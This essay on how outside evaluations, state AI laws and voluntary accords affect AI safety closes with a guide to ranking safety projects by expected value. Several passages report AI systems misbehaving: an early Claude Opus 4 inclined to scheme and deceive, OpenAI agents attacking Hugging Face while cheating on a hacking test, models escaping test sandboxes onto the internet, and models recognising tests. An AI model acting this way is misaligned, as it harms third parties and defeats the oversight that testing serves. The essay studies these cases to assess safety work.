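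In September, Anthropic and OpenAI promised to let outside evaluators work inside the company with access like an employee's. The non-profit evaluator METR has since started work on these terms at Anthropic and will publish its results, according to Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026). Anthropic also chose the consultancy Accenture as an evaluator. The two companies already had a joint business group, and Anthropic is paying for the evaluation, according to Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue*. The joint group seems to conflict with AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter whose signatories want evaluators to have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

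OpenAI announced four assessors in November. The table gives their main terms, as described by the blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*.

| Assessor | Task | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Find out whether models could secretly work against their developers, and whether OpenAI would notice | Six people for four months; two public reports, from which OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential details |
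| METR | Look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run of reinforcement learning (training by reward) | A narrower study than METR had proposed |
| Transluce | Judge the quality of OpenAI's own alignment tests | Six weeks; no public results on models that only OpenAI uses |
| Goodfire | Study what happens inside models during training | Mainly for OpenAI's own researchers, with some findings made public |

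These terms give the assessors much less access than an employee has. They cannot read the company's internal messages, and OpenAI limits which staff they can talk to. None of the four is checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety rules. OpenAI replied that no standards exist yet for this kind of work and that assessors can ask to speak to more people, according to HeadTopics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a reprint of an NPR report. Apollo Research can publish what employees tell it only with OpenAI's confirmation or independent proof. It did obtain one useful protection, which allows it to report any refusal to confirm something and explain how that refusal limits the conclusions.

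Employees may be reluctant to talk to outside evaluators at all. In autumn 2026 OpenAI dismissed three employees for breaking its rules on sensitive information. According to CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight*, two of them believe the real reason was how they had communicated with evaluators. OpenAI disputes their account, but the dismissals may make other employees more cautious whichever side is right.

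### How well the tests work

For most of these tests, a model's results before release do not reliably predict how useful or dangerous it will be afterwards. The International AI Safety Report, a review led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, calls this the *evaluation gap*.

One reason is that testers may not have the version that people will use. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes how this happened with Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model known for its skill at hacking. Some testers had an early version, which was about as good as OpenAI's GPT-5.5, but the version Anthropic gave its partners in April 2026 was much stronger. Many of the tests were also so easy that both models scored close to the maximum, which hid the difference.

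OpenAI explains that results also depend on the *harness*, the software that gives a model its tools and helps it keep track of a long task. A tester with a poor harness will underestimate what a skilled criminal could do with the same model. Results are also less reliable when models recognise tests, as Sonnet 4.5 did. Brundage and colleagues warn that even a sound result may mislead within days or weeks, because companies keep changing their models and the software around them.

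Even careful tests can leave the most important question unanswered. Britain's AI Security Institute tested whether Mythos Preview could carry out multi-step attacks on simulated computer networks. The institute's report, *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*, describes the model as a step up from earlier ones. According to Epoch AI, it completed one of the simulated attacks in 3 of 10 attempts, and no other model had completed that attack. Ten attempts are too few for a precise estimate, since any true success rate from about 7 to 65 percent would fit the result. The journalist Quinn reports that the institute also could not tell whether the model could do much against well-defended systems, which is what hospitals and banks would want to know.

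Evaluators may also have more material than they can read. After the Hugging Face incident, three outside researchers investigated OpenAI, at first with two days on site and eventually with six. They had so much to examine that they left most of the analysis to AI agents. One of them later complained that the agents' work was often wrong, overconfident or hard to understand, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). Wider access might have achieved little for these investigators without more staff or better tools.

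Nobody knows how often tests miss a real danger. To measure this, researchers would need a list of dangerous things that models had done, and would then check whether earlier tests had given warning of each. Such a list may now exist. California's attorney general says OpenAI has admitted losing control of its agents at least 80 times during testing, according to The Vanguard USA's *California AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*. But his office says the company has not answered its detailed questions about these incidents.

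Testing can cause harm directly, which the audit map left out. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face while trying to cheat on a hacking test. In separate incidents, OpenAI models reached the public internet during hacking tests run by outsiders. The AI Security Institute had deliberately switched on internet access to make its test realistic, while the security company Irregular had meant its test to be isolated. Testers often remove a model's safeguards to see everything it can do, so an escape from a test can be more dangerous than the same behaviour in an ordinary product.

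### Whether results change decisions

OpenAI says that outside assessments have shaped its decisions about releasing models, but this is only weak evidence. Three decisions by Anthropic provide stronger evidence.

In 2025 Apollo Research tested an early version of Claude Opus 4 and advised Anthropic not to release it, because the model was unusually willing to scheme and deceive. Anthropic did not release that version. But according to Anthropic's report on the model, its own staff had found a similar problem, a readiness to follow harmful instructions, and had reduced it with further training. Apollo's advice came before the decision and matched it, so the claim that the audit influenced Anthropic passes an easy hoop test, but Anthropic would probably have fixed the model anyway.

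Anthropic released Opus 4 with extra safeguards in May 2025. Its safety policy already required these for any model that could substantially help people with basic technical training make biological, chemical or nuclear weapons. Anthropic said it had not established that Opus 4 could do this, but could no longer rule it out. In one trial, people wrote plans for acquiring a biological weapon. Those with only the internet scored 25 percent on average, and those who also had Opus 4 scored 63 percent. Anthropic added filters that blocked help with such weapons, and made the model harder to steal.

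The tests probably caused this decision, because Anthropic treated two models differently in a way that matched their test results. On the same day, and under the same commercial pressure, it released a less capable model, Claude Sonnet 4, without the extra safeguards. People who used Sonnet 4 in the weapons trial had scored 42 percent.

The tests may still have had only a modest effect. Anthropic had been developing the filters for months and expected to need them eventually, so the results may have determined only which model got them first. Anthropic could also change the policy itself, and shortly before the release it narrowed the security requirement so that the company no longer had to stop certain kinds of insider. Anthropic ran or commissioned most of the tests, so the case is better evidence that companies act on their own findings than that they act on outsiders' findings.

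In April 2026 Anthropic withheld its model Mythos Preview from the public, citing the model's leap in hacking ability. It gave access only to selected organisations, so that they could find and repair weaknesses in their own systems before criminals found them. The first group included Microsoft, Apple and JPMorgan Chase, according to Scientific American's *What is Mythos, Anthropic’s unreleased AI model*.

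Epoch AI, a research group, examined that claim two months later by combining about 15 sets of hacking tests into one index. On this index, Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with an uncertainty range of 3 to 13 months. The tests mostly measured how well a model can turn a known weakness into a working attack.

The evidence that Mythos Preview was much better at finding flaws was weaker. The number of serious flaws that 21 large organisations recorded was 142 percent above their 2025 baseline in April and 262 percent above it in May. But Anthropic had also offered its partners up to $100 million in credits for using the model, so they were searching much harder than before, and the counts alone cannot show how much of the increase came from the model's skill. The maintainers of curl, a widely used program that other AI tools had already checked, got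 one minor flaw and four false alarms from Mythos Preview.

A test result can cause a decision even if the result is partly wrong, so Epoch AI's review does not settle why Anthropic held the model back. The company might have wanted publicity, or have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Its choice of partners and its free credits for repairing software fit its own explanation better than these alternatives, though some of the partners were also valuable customers. A company that was merely short of computing power would have had a reason to sell access to the highest bidder and little reason to give credits away. Minutes of the decision would be much stronger evidence, but Anthropic has not published any.

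The case provides little evidence about the effect of outside audits. The AI Security Institute published its results after Anthropic had announced the restriction. The results support Anthropic's claim about the model but do not show that an outsider influenced the decision.

### From a report to a law in California

A policy proposal usually has to get through a legislature before it can change a company's conduct. California has twice tried to pass a law on the most advanced AI models, with different results.

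Scott Wiener, a California state senator, introduced SB 1047 in February 2024. The advocacy arm of the Center for AI Safety co-sponsored it. The bill would have required developers of the models that cost the most to train to write safety plans, be able to shut their models down, and hire outside auditors every year. The legislature passed it, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024. He objected that it applied only to the largest models, and that it applied to them even when they weren't used for anything risky.

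Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. Their final report, in June 2025, recommended more openness from developers, protection for whistleblowers and a system for reporting incidents. In July Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, and said he had based it on the report. Newsom signed the bill in September.

The step from paper to bill is unusually clear in this case because the bill's author named his source, and the dates and contents match. But the governor had commissioned the report himself, so legislators who wanted to avoid another veto had a strong reason to follow it. They would have no such reason to follow an unsolicited think tank paper, the kind that Green-Lowe's complaint about good policy ideas sitting online for years concerns.

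A bill can also pass without the provision its supporters most wanted. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reported that SB 53 became weaker after the technology industry lobbied against it. The July 2025 version would have required outside audits from 2030, but the final version did not, so a group campaigning for audits could not count the law as a success on that issue.

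The law took effect in January 2026, almost two years after Wiener introduced the first bill, but it may not last. That month, the US Justice Department set up a task force solely to challenge state AI laws that conflict with federal policy, according to Wilson Center's *America's AI Action Plan After One Year*.

### What the law has changed so far

Adoption, compliance and effect are separate outcomes for a proposed rule, and evidence for one is often mistaken for evidence of another. A rule is *adopted* when a legislature or company accepts it. A company *complies* when it does what the rule requires. The rule has an *effect* only if the company behaves differently from how it would have behaved without it.

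SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework explaining how they assess and reduce the risk of a catastrophe, and to report the most serious incidents to the state. The maximum fine is $1 million per violation.

There is some evidence of compliance. OpenAI has published a *Frontier Governance Framework*, which it names as the framework that the Californian law requires and says is meant to explain how the company meets its legal duties. This is close to conclusive evidence that regulation caused OpenAI to write the document, though the document also covers European rules.

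The evidence that the law affected safety is much weaker, because OpenAI describes the framework as a record of its *current* processes. OpenAI had published a safety policy in 2023, long before any law required one. The law may still affect safety later by making such policies harder to abandon.

The Hugging Face incident was an early test of California's first AI safety law, which did not cover it (Pho, 2026, *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks*). One likely reason is that the law counts a developer's loss of control of a model as a reportable incident only if someone dies or is injured. SB 1047 might not have prevented the hack either. Its audits could have revealed weak security, but the bill targeted much larger harms, such as mass deaths or at least $500 million in damage.

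A month after the hack, OpenAI asked California to strengthen SB 53, which it had previously opposed (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*). The timing suggests that the hack changed the company's position more than any new research did. The earlier policy work was still useful, because OpenAI could not have asked for amendments without an existing law.

In November the state's attorney general, Rob Bonta, sued OpenAI over the incident. He alleges public nuisance and unfair competition, according to CBS News' *California AG sues OpenAI over Hugging Face hack*. Both areas of law are much older than SB 53. No court has ruled on the allegations, and OpenAI objects that every major AI company faces the same problem.

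The suit might change OpenAI's conduct more than SB 53 can. Bonta wants a judge to order new practices and make the company give up any profits from the old ones. In the earlier hypothetical, a month's delay cost a developer $50 million. A $1 million fine would give the developer little reason to accept that delay, but losing a product's profits could be reason enough.

### Promises without penalties

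Companies have also made safety promises that no law enforces. In 2023 the White House persuaded leading AI companies to accept eight commitments, including outside testing and the protection of *model weights*, the numbers that make up a trained model. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored 16 of the companies on what they had made public. The average score was about 50 percent, and the highest was OpenAI's 83 percent. Eleven of the 16 scored zero for protecting their weights.

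These scores measure disclosure rather than conduct. A company would score zero if it guarded its weights well but kept its methods secret, and would score highly for publishing a good policy that it ignored. The scores also don't show whether the promises changed what companies did. FedScoop's *Where Biden’s voluntary AI commitments go from here* describes progress in several areas, such as companies trying to find flaws in their own models, but notes that the companies might have done the same work without any pledge.

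A company can also keep a safety commitment that doesn't cover the harm that occurs. In a February 2025 report on its commitments, OpenAI (2025) explained how it checked, before releasing a model, that its safety measures had reduced risks to an acceptable level. The agents that attacked Hugging Face caused harm before any such check was due.

The newest promises are in the White House accord of 29 September 2026, which President Trump signed with Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI (now part of SpaceX). Each company agreed to monitor its models, have an internal team check that the monitoring works, bring in an independent auditor or evaluator, and have a board committee oversee the results. Republic World's *‘Morally Binding’ But Voluntary* quotes a line that leaves room for making these steps law.

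The accord has no penalties, and no government agency supervises it. It also sets no standard for the audits, as National Law Review's *Trump’s AI Accord* points out. Several companies that attended the White House meeting, including Microsoft, did not sign, according to Hindustan Times' *Multiple AI CEOs met Trump. Only 6 signed his ‘super intelligence’ accord*.

On 3 December the six companies agreed that by 31 December each would form its internal team, hire an outside auditor and announce a plan for its technical controls. They also agreed that by 31 January 2027 each would have minimum standards for those controls and would aim to hold a board committee meeting to review its compliance, according to Reuters' *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday*.

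Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to 'monitor model safety'* that the auditors have no deadline for finishing. A company could therefore keep its December promise by signing a contract. Oddly, the auditors may also start work a month before the companies have agreed on standards to audit against. A later check on the accord should count completed audits and the changes that followed them, since six contracts would show only that the companies had complied with the easiest part.

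It is hard to say how much of this the accord has caused. OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of its commitments under the accord, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. But its chief executive, Sam Altman, promised outside evaluators employee-level access on 12 September, more than two weeks before the signing. The accord cannot have caused that promise, although it may have led OpenAI to act on it sooner. It may also have given the company an easier standard to meet. thezvi thinks the November terms plausibly meet the accord but clearly fall short of Altman's promise.

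The accord could matter more for the other signatories. If Meta or Nvidia hires its first outside safety auditor in late December, after years without one, the deadline will be the obvious explanation.

### From changed conduct to less harm

For both audits and laws, the hardest step to observe is the one from a change in a company's conduct to less harm. If a filter stops someone from making a weapon, there is no attack to record, and there might have been none without the filter.

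Counting incidents does not solve the problem, because safer companies may report more of them. In an invented example, a company's agents escape from their test environments 100 times a year, and the company notices 20 of these escapes. After an audit, it tightens its security and improves its monitoring. The agents now escape 50 times a year, and the company notices 30. Recorded escapes have risen by half even though the actual number has halved. Similarly, the 80 incidents in the Californian lawsuit show that something was wrong at OpenAI, but a rival with a shorter list might only have looked less carefully.

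Criminals can also move to another developer's model, which limits what Anthropic could have achieved by holding back Mythos Preview. Epoch AI estimated that GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead of the trend in hacking ability and that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead. If the two models had come out at the same time, the gap between them would have equalled roughly four months of ordinary progress. That is a reasonable estimate of how long the restriction kept such abilities from criminals, provided that no other developer released a stronger model in the meantime. The uncertainty ranges of Epoch AI's two estimates overlap, so the true figure could be close to zero.

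Four months might still have been valuable if the partners used them to repair important software. Researchers could look for an effect by comparing later attacks on software the partners had checked with attacks on similar software nobody had checked. The comparison would be imperfect because Anthropic chose the partners and most of them already had strong security.

The lack of a catastrophe after GPT-5.5's launch, which sceptics have pointed out, is weak evidence because it covers only a few months. The April version of Mythos Preview was also considerably better than GPT-5.5 at exploiting flaws.

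The policy route has even more steps between the rule and the harm. SB 53 mostly requires documents and reports. A published framework reduces harm only if it leads somebody to act differently, perhaps an engineer who now has to follow it or an official who notices that the company did not. Outsiders can read the framework but can seldom see what happens inside the company. Even Bonta, who has the legal power to demand records, complained that OpenAI had answered his subpoenas mostly with public information and redacted messages.

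The table sets out the best evidence for each step on the two routes.

| Step | Best evidence | Kind of evidence | What is missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Testing:** outsiders get access | METR works inside Anthropic, and four assessors have agreements with OpenAI | Announcements and published terms | Access that a company cannot refuse or narrow |
| Tests detect the danger | The AI Security Institute's simulated attacks; Epoch AI's index of hacking tests | Controlled tests | How often tests miss dangers that are really there |
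| The result changes a decision | Anthropic added safeguards to Opus 4 but not to Sonnet 4 | A comparison of two models from one company, mainly using its own tests | Records of the decision, and a clear case in which an outsider's finding changed one |
| The decision reduces harm | A possible delay of about four months before criminals could use a model like Mythos Preview | An estimate from test scores | Any observation of attacks that the delay prevented |
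| **Policy:** a proposal becomes a bill | Wiener based SB 53 on the report that Newsom had commissioned | The author's own statement, with matching dates and contents | Similar evidence for reports that no politician had requested |
| The bill becomes law | Newsom vetoed SB 1047 and signed SB 53 | Public record | How many comparable proposals fail, and what they lose on the way |
| Companies comply | OpenAI published the framework that SB 53 requires | A company document | An independent check that OpenAI follows it |
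| Companies keep voluntary promises | Sixteen companies averaged about half marks on the 2023 commitments | Outside scores based on public disclosures | Evidence of undisclosed conduct, and completed audits under the accord |
| The rule or promise changes conduct | OpenAI wrote its framework to meet legal duties | The company's own explanation | What OpenAI would have done without the law |
| The change reduces harm | None | None | A way to estimate harm without the rule, and reliable counts of incidents |

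## From the map to a priority

Funders have to choose between projects even though nobody has observed the last step of most theories of change. To compare two projects that cost the same, a funder can estimate the *expected benefit* of each:

(chance of success × benefit) − (chance of backfire × harm).

In the audit example, the plausibilities of the five steps multiply to a 0.036 chance of preventing serious harm. Suppose the harm would be a loss of 100 units, where a unit is any measure the funder can apply to every project, such as lives. If we ignore the risk of backfire, the audit's expected benefit is 0.036 × 100 = 3.6 units. Another project costs the same and is certain to prevent a loss of 2 units, perhaps by repairing a known flaw in hospital software. (These numbers are invented too.) The audit has the higher expected benefit, although it will probably achieve nothing.

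A funder with a large budget has good reason to accept those odds. Fifty such audits would prevent 180 units of loss on average, compared with 100 for fifty of the safe projects. If the audits' results were independent, the chance that at least one succeeded would be 84 percent. The chance would be lower if they all relied on the same tests.

### Counting the harm from backfire

An audit can backfire by giving people false confidence in a dangerous model. If there is a 0.02 chance that this causes a loss of 100 units, the audit's expected benefit falls by 2 units to 1.6, and the safe project becomes the better choice. The same is true for any chance of backfire above 0.016.

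Drawing the backfire as a separate route makes its probability easier to discuss. Out of 100 dangerous models, the auditors get access to 80 and miss the danger in 40 of those. A 0.02 chance of backfire means that in two of those 40 cases, people trust the clean result and suffer a loss they would otherwise have avoided. The funder can then ask whether one missed danger in 20 would lead to such a loss.

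Drawing the route also shows how to improve the audit. Better tests that raise detection from 0.5 to 0.6 would prevent more harm and leave fewer missed dangers to cause false confidence. They would raise the audit's net value from 1.6 to 2.7 units, a gain of 1.1. A calculation that ignored backfire would show a gain of only 0.7. Halving the chance that a clean result misleads people would add almost as much value as this improvement in detection. Auditors could perhaps do this by stating prominently what their tests could not rule out, which would probably cost much less than inventing better tests.

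### Why the best-looking project tends to disappoint

A funder who estimates the value of many projects will overestimate some and underestimate others. The top-ranked project is likely to be one of the overestimated ones, because overestimating a project raises its rank. Smith and Winkler (2006) named this problem the *optimizer's curse*. It occurs even if the funder's estimates are not too high on average.

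*The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* quotes an example from Stuart Russell and Peter Norvig's textbook in which several options are all equally good. With three options, the highest estimate is too high by an average of 0.85 standard deviations of the estimating error, and with 30 options by about two. The overestimate therefore grows as the list of candidates gets longer.

Real differences between the options reduce the problem, but less than Smith and Winkler first reported. For three options whose true values were one standard deviation apart, they originally reported an average disappointment of 0.22. Smith and Winkler (2007) corrected this to 0.54 after finding an error in their simulation. In that case the decision-maker picks the best option 73 percent of the time but still expects too much of it.

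Andrew Gelman points out in *The optimizer's curse* (2026) that the curse biases the estimate but does not necessarily lead to a bad decision. If all the estimates are equally reliable, the project with the highest estimate is still the best bet, and the funder should expect less from it than estimated.

Picking the option with the highest estimate can be the wrong decision when some estimates are much less reliable than others. A commenter on *The Optimizer’s Curse and How to Beat It* gives the example of ten boxes of gold coins, each labelled with a number. One box is accurately labelled 50. The other nine each hold 45 coins, but their labels include large random errors, and the highest is 60. Anyone who picks the box labelled 60 gets 15 fewer coins than expected and 5 fewer than the accurately labelled box holds.

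AI safety may resemble the nine unreliable boxes. A commenter on *The Optimizer's Curse and Wrong-Way Reductions* worries that people are much less certain about the value of AI safety research than about the short-term benefits of giving cash to poor people. When funders compare the two, a large error is therefore more likely to put the research on top than the cash.

### Adjusting an estimate for weak evidence

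Smith and Winkler's remedy is to combine each estimate with a *prior*, which is what the funder would have believed about the project before analysing it. The stronger the estimate, the further the funder should move from the prior towards it.

The calculation uses *variance*, the square of the standard deviation. Suppose that similar projects are worth 1 unit on average, and that their true values vary around this average with a variance of 1. If the true values and the errors both follow a normal distribution, the familiar bell curve, the adjusted estimate is

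prior mean + w × (estimate − prior mean),

where the weight w is the prior variance divided by the sum of the prior variance and the error variance.

The estimate of 3.6 for the audit, which leaves out backfire, comes from multiplying five guesses. Suppose its error variance is 9, so an error of 3 units in either direction would be ordinary. This isn't extreme, since changing each of the five plausibilities by 0.1 moved the result as low as 1.1 and as high as 9.1. Suppose the value of the software project is also an estimate, but a more precise one, with an error variance of 0.25.

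| | Audit | Software project |
|---|---|---|
| Original estimate | 3.6 | 2 |
| Error variance | 9 | 0.25 |
| Weight on the estimate | 1/(1 + 9) = 0.1 | 1/(1 + 0.25) = 0.8 |
| Adjusted estimate | 1 + 0.1 × 2.6 = 1.26 | 1 + 0.8 × 1 = 1.8 |

The software project now ranks above the audit, even without any backfire. Better evidence could reverse the order again. If further study left the audit's estimate at 3.6 but cut its error variance to 1, its adjusted value would be 2.3. At that estimate, the audit ranks above the software project if its error variance is below 2.25.

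The result also depends on the prior, and one reader of *The Optimizer's Curse and How to Beat It* objected that the right prior isn't obvious. If the true values of similar projects had a variance of 9 instead of 1, the adjusted values would be 2.3 for the audit and 1.97 for the software project. A funder who thinks a few AI safety projects are worth far more than the rest should adjust high estimates less than one who thinks most are about equally useful. The Apollo Research founder's statement that his company owes its existence to one training programme is some evidence for a wide spread. But the spread is hard to measure because nobody has observed any project's true value.

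Funders can also overcorrect. If they have already lowered each step's plausibility to allow for optimism, they should use a smaller error variance or a different prior to avoid counting the same doubt twice.

### One chain of reasoning or several points of view

*Sequence thinking vs. cluster thinking*, published in 2014 by Holden Karnofsky, a co-founder of the charity evaluator GiveWell, describes two ways of making such choices. In *sequence thinking*, the funder uses a single model, breaking the question into parts, making a best guess for each, and accepting whatever answer follows. Multiplying the probabilities of the steps in a theory of change is an example. In *cluster thinking*, the funder considers the decision from several points of view and limits how much any uncertain one can count.

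A cluster thinker assessing the audit would treat the 3.6 as one point of view. Others might come from how well outside inspections have worked in other industries, whether former employees of AI companies expect managers to listen, and how good the auditors' past work has been. If most of these are discouraging, the cluster thinker may reject the audit even without finding a mistake in the calculation.

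Karnofsky compares a charity that vaccinates children with one that does research to make space colonisation more likely. A sequence thinker might reduce the estimated value of the space charity by 95 percent because its work is speculative, and then by 75, 80 and 95 percent for other reasons. Together, those reductions divide the estimate by 8,000. The space charity can still rank higher, because someone may value colonising space millions of times more than a vaccine. In cluster thinking, an uncertain argument that one cause is 100,000 times as good as another gets no more weight than an uncertain argument that it is ten times as good.

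Karnofsky gives several reasons for limiting the weight of any one argument in a final decision. A long calculation can be badly wrong because of one bad number. If the true plausibility of step 4 in the audit were 0.005 instead of 0.5, the audit's value would fall from 3.6 to 0.036, however good the other four estimates were. Successful forecasting systems usually combine several models and don't let one extreme result decide the outcome. People also make mistakes they can't detect in themselves. A drunk person who has worked out that jumping from a height is a good idea should distrust the whole argument instead of adjusting one of its numbers. Karnofsky adds that fanatics have sometimes used a single overriding goal to justify terrible acts, and that limiting each argument's weight gives some protection against this.

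The formula for adjusting estimates gives further support for limiting uncertain arguments if larger estimates also have larger errors. Suppose the standard deviation of the error equals the estimate, and the prior is the same as before. An estimate of 2 then gives an adjusted value of 1.20, an estimate of 10 gives 1.09, and an estimate of 1,000 gives 1.00, so the largest estimate has the least effect. But if the error variance stays at 9 however large the estimate is, an estimate of 1,000 gives about 101, and a large enough estimate will always outrank the others. Whether to limit uncertain arguments thus depends partly on whether the people who make the biggest claims are also the least reliable.

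Karnofsky thinks the world needs more sequence thinking, even though he prefers cluster thinking for the final choice. A chain of explicit steps lets others see where they disagree. It can also lead to an unusual conclusion that common sense would have ruled out, and it is often necessary for understanding a subject deeply. He reports that GiveWell's cost-effectiveness calculations had probably been more useful for raising new questions than for showing which charities were better.

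The main objection to cluster thinking is that it may undervalue the most important work. Karnofsky concedes that it can produce strange results, such as giving equal weight to "this charity seems better run" and "that charity's goal is 200 billion times as important". He also admits he was slow to accept several ideas he later considered extremely important, including some people's views about the most worrying global catastrophes. He had mistaken them for naive chains of logic and underestimated how much research was behind them.

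He advises people with a speculative argument to reduce its uncertainty, because showing that it contains no obvious mistake is not enough. This is good advice for an audit's early steps, but it is harder to follow for the last step, which cannot be observed. A strict limit could therefore hold back work on rare disasters for as long as they remain rare. Without any limit, however, funders would have to support whoever claimed to be preventing the largest disaster. As a middle course, Karnofsky suggests supporting a promising but unproven idea in ways that expose it to criticism and help improve it. For the audit, this could mean paying for a small trial of one step before funding the whole programme.

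### Which step to test first

A test is worth paying for only if its result could change the decision. Suppose a funder could learn from a test, in advance, whether step 5 of the audit, preventing harm, will work. That step has a plausibility of 0.3. Without the test, the funder chooses the audit and expects 3.6 units, before accounting for backfire and the adjustment for weak evidence.

If the test shows that step 5 will work, the audit's chance of success rises to 0.12 and the funder expects 12 units from it. If the test shows that step 5 will fail, the funder switches to the software project and gets 2. The average is

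(0.3 × 12) + (0.7 × 2) = 5.0.

The test is therefore worth 5.0 − 3.6 = 1.4 units. All of the gain comes from the 70 percent of cases in which the funder avoids a useless audit and gets 2 units instead. By the same reasoning, testing any other step is worth that step's chance of failure multiplied by 2 units.

| Causal step | Plausibility | Value of knowing in advance |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Access in time | 0.8 | 0.4 |
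| 2. Detection | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 3. Acceptance | 0.6 | 0.8 |
| 4. Delay or new safeguards | 0.5 | 1.0 |
| 5. Harm prevented | 0.3 | 1.4 |

If all the tests cost the same and are always accurate, the funder should start with the least plausible step, provided the audit is already the favourite. With backfire included, the audit is worth 1.6 units, so the funder would choose the software project, which is worth 2. Learning that the auditors will get access would only raise the audit's value to 2, the same as the software project, so testing step 1 would be worth nothing. Testing step 5 would be worth 2.4 units, because a good result would raise the audit's value to 10.

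The effort needed to check a step can also change the order. A phone call may settle whether a company will grant access, while a study of step 5 could take a year. The funder should make the call first, because a refusal would make the study unnecessary. Karnofsky notes that the numbers that dominate a calculation are often the hardest to learn more about, and step 5 of the audit is an example.

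Test results can also be wrong. If the study of step 5 gives the right answer 80 percent of the time, whether or not the step will work, its value falls from 1.4 units to 0.52, about half the value of a perfect test of detection. Below about 68 percent accuracy, the study is worth nothing, because the funder should choose the audit whatever the result. A cheap but unreliable study can therefore waste money even when it addresses the biggest uncertainty on the map.

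The model may also be released while the funder waits for a result, and the audit can then no longer affect that release. Waiting for a perfect test of step 5 is worthwhile only if the delay destroys less than 28 percent of the value of both projects, because a 28 percent loss would reduce the 5.0 from waiting to the 3.6 that the funder could have had by acting at once.

This way of valuing a test counts only its effect on the decision to fund the audit. A trial that shows why auditors miss dangers may also help them miss fewer, so a funder who expects to pay for many audits could have good reason to test detection first, even though step 5 is less plausible.

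### How much evidence to demand before acting

Governments face the same choice between acting and waiting, which the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) calls the "evidence dilemma". AI changes quickly, but evidence about its risks is slow to arrive. Governments that act early may lock in measures that don't work or do harm, while those that wait for conclusive evidence may leave people unprotected. The report makes no policy recommendations, so it does not say which mistake is worse.

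Many people want a high standard of evidence for regulating AI. In his 2024 veto of SB 1047, Governor Newsom called for rules based on empirical evidence and science. Zoe Lofgren and other members of Congress had told him there was little scientific evidence that advanced models would cause mass casualties. The same year, Rishi Bommasani and 16 colleagues argued that governments should adopt "highly committal" policies only when the evidence of risk meets a high standard. The investor Martin Casado wanted regulators to wait until they understood AI's *marginal risk*, the danger it adds beyond that of existing computer systems.

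Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell (2025), in *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy*, reply that the available evidence is biased, partly because companies choose what to disclose. Microsoft, for example, never published a report on why its Bing chatbot threatened some users in 2023. Technology companies also fund or employ many of the researchers who study AI. A record of success can also hide a danger, as it did for the space shuttle Challenger, which completed nine flights before exploding during its tenth launch.

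Casper and colleagues also compare recent calls for evidence with a cancer doctor's testimony to Congress in 1965, which opposed any action on tobacco without "reasonably positive evidence". The comparison shows that industries can use a demand for evidence to delay regulation. It doesn't show how often such a demand is mistaken, because their examples (tobacco, acid rain, the ozone layer and climate change) are all dangers that turned out to be real. Estimating that would also require examples of feared dangers that turned out not to be real.

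Casper and colleagues' strongest argument relies on the distinction between *substantive* regulation, which limits what developers may do with their systems, and *process* regulation, which limits how they go about it. A ban on a food ingredient is substantive, while a requirement to print nutrition facts concerns process. They accept that weak evidence can be a reason to postpone a substantive rule, but they consider it a reason to adopt a process rule, which can produce the missing evidence.

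They list 15 such measures, including a register of the most advanced models, outside risk assessments, reports of serious incidents and protection for whistleblowers. By their count, the European Union had fully adopted nine by February 2025 and the United States one. Without such rules, companies have a reason to avoid collecting evidence. Lawyers commonly advise them not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the document in court.

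Casper and colleagues call the harm from a badly aimed registration rule practically negligible, since it would only make a few companies do unnecessary paperwork. That may be too generous, because paperwork, like audits, can create false confidence. A process rule is also a kind of test, so it is useful only if someone reads the results and might act differently because of them. OpenAI's framework under SB 53, for example, has not yet changed any known decision.

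The two sides agree more than they appear to. Bommasani and colleagues also asked for a registry and incident reports, although Casper and colleagues complain that the proposal gave regulators no particular role in either. By 2025, supporters of evidence-based policy were recommending that governments encourage testing before release, require companies to disclose more, and protect independent researchers from legal action. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), which SB 53 drew on, likewise recommended policies that generate evidence. It counted systematic analysis as evidence, along with experiments, because the science of testing AI is still immature.

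Expected benefit helps to explain why different rules need different standards of evidence. Suppose a danger would cause a loss of 100 units if it were real, and either of two rules would prevent all of it. A reporting rule that itself causes a loss of 1 unit is worth adopting if the danger has more than a 1 percent chance of being real. A ban that causes a loss of 40 units needs a chance above 40 percent. Someone can therefore support the reporting rule and oppose the ban without being inconsistent. Governments can also agree in advance which findings would justify the ban, so that people who disagree about the danger can still agree on what to do if it appears.

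The standard of evidence also depends on who is in power. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026) reports that the Biden administration told federal agencies in 2021 to rely on the "best available science and data". The Trump administration withdrew that instruction and told agencies to use reproducible, transparent science. If applied strictly, the second standard would be hard to meet for tests of unreleased AI models, because outsiders often can't repeat those tests.

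### How one review ranked AI safety projects

Rethink Priorities, a research organisation, commissioned Michael Dickens to look for neglected work that would help the development of advanced AI go well. For each idea, he wrote a theory of change, listed the organisations already working on it, and gave arguments for and against. He did not put numbers on the steps. The table gives his four favourites, which he deliberately left unranked.

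| Project | Theory of change | A doubt he raises |
|---|---|---|
| Talk to policymakers about the risk of human extinction | Safety laws, and perhaps a treaty, become more likely | Advocacy can backfire |
| Write model laws | Politicians who would support a bill but not draft one can sponsor it | It may be too early to know how to regulate AI |
| Persuade AI companies to train models to consider animals | Methods that teach models human preferences can also teach them regard for animals | The methods may not work on much more capable AI |
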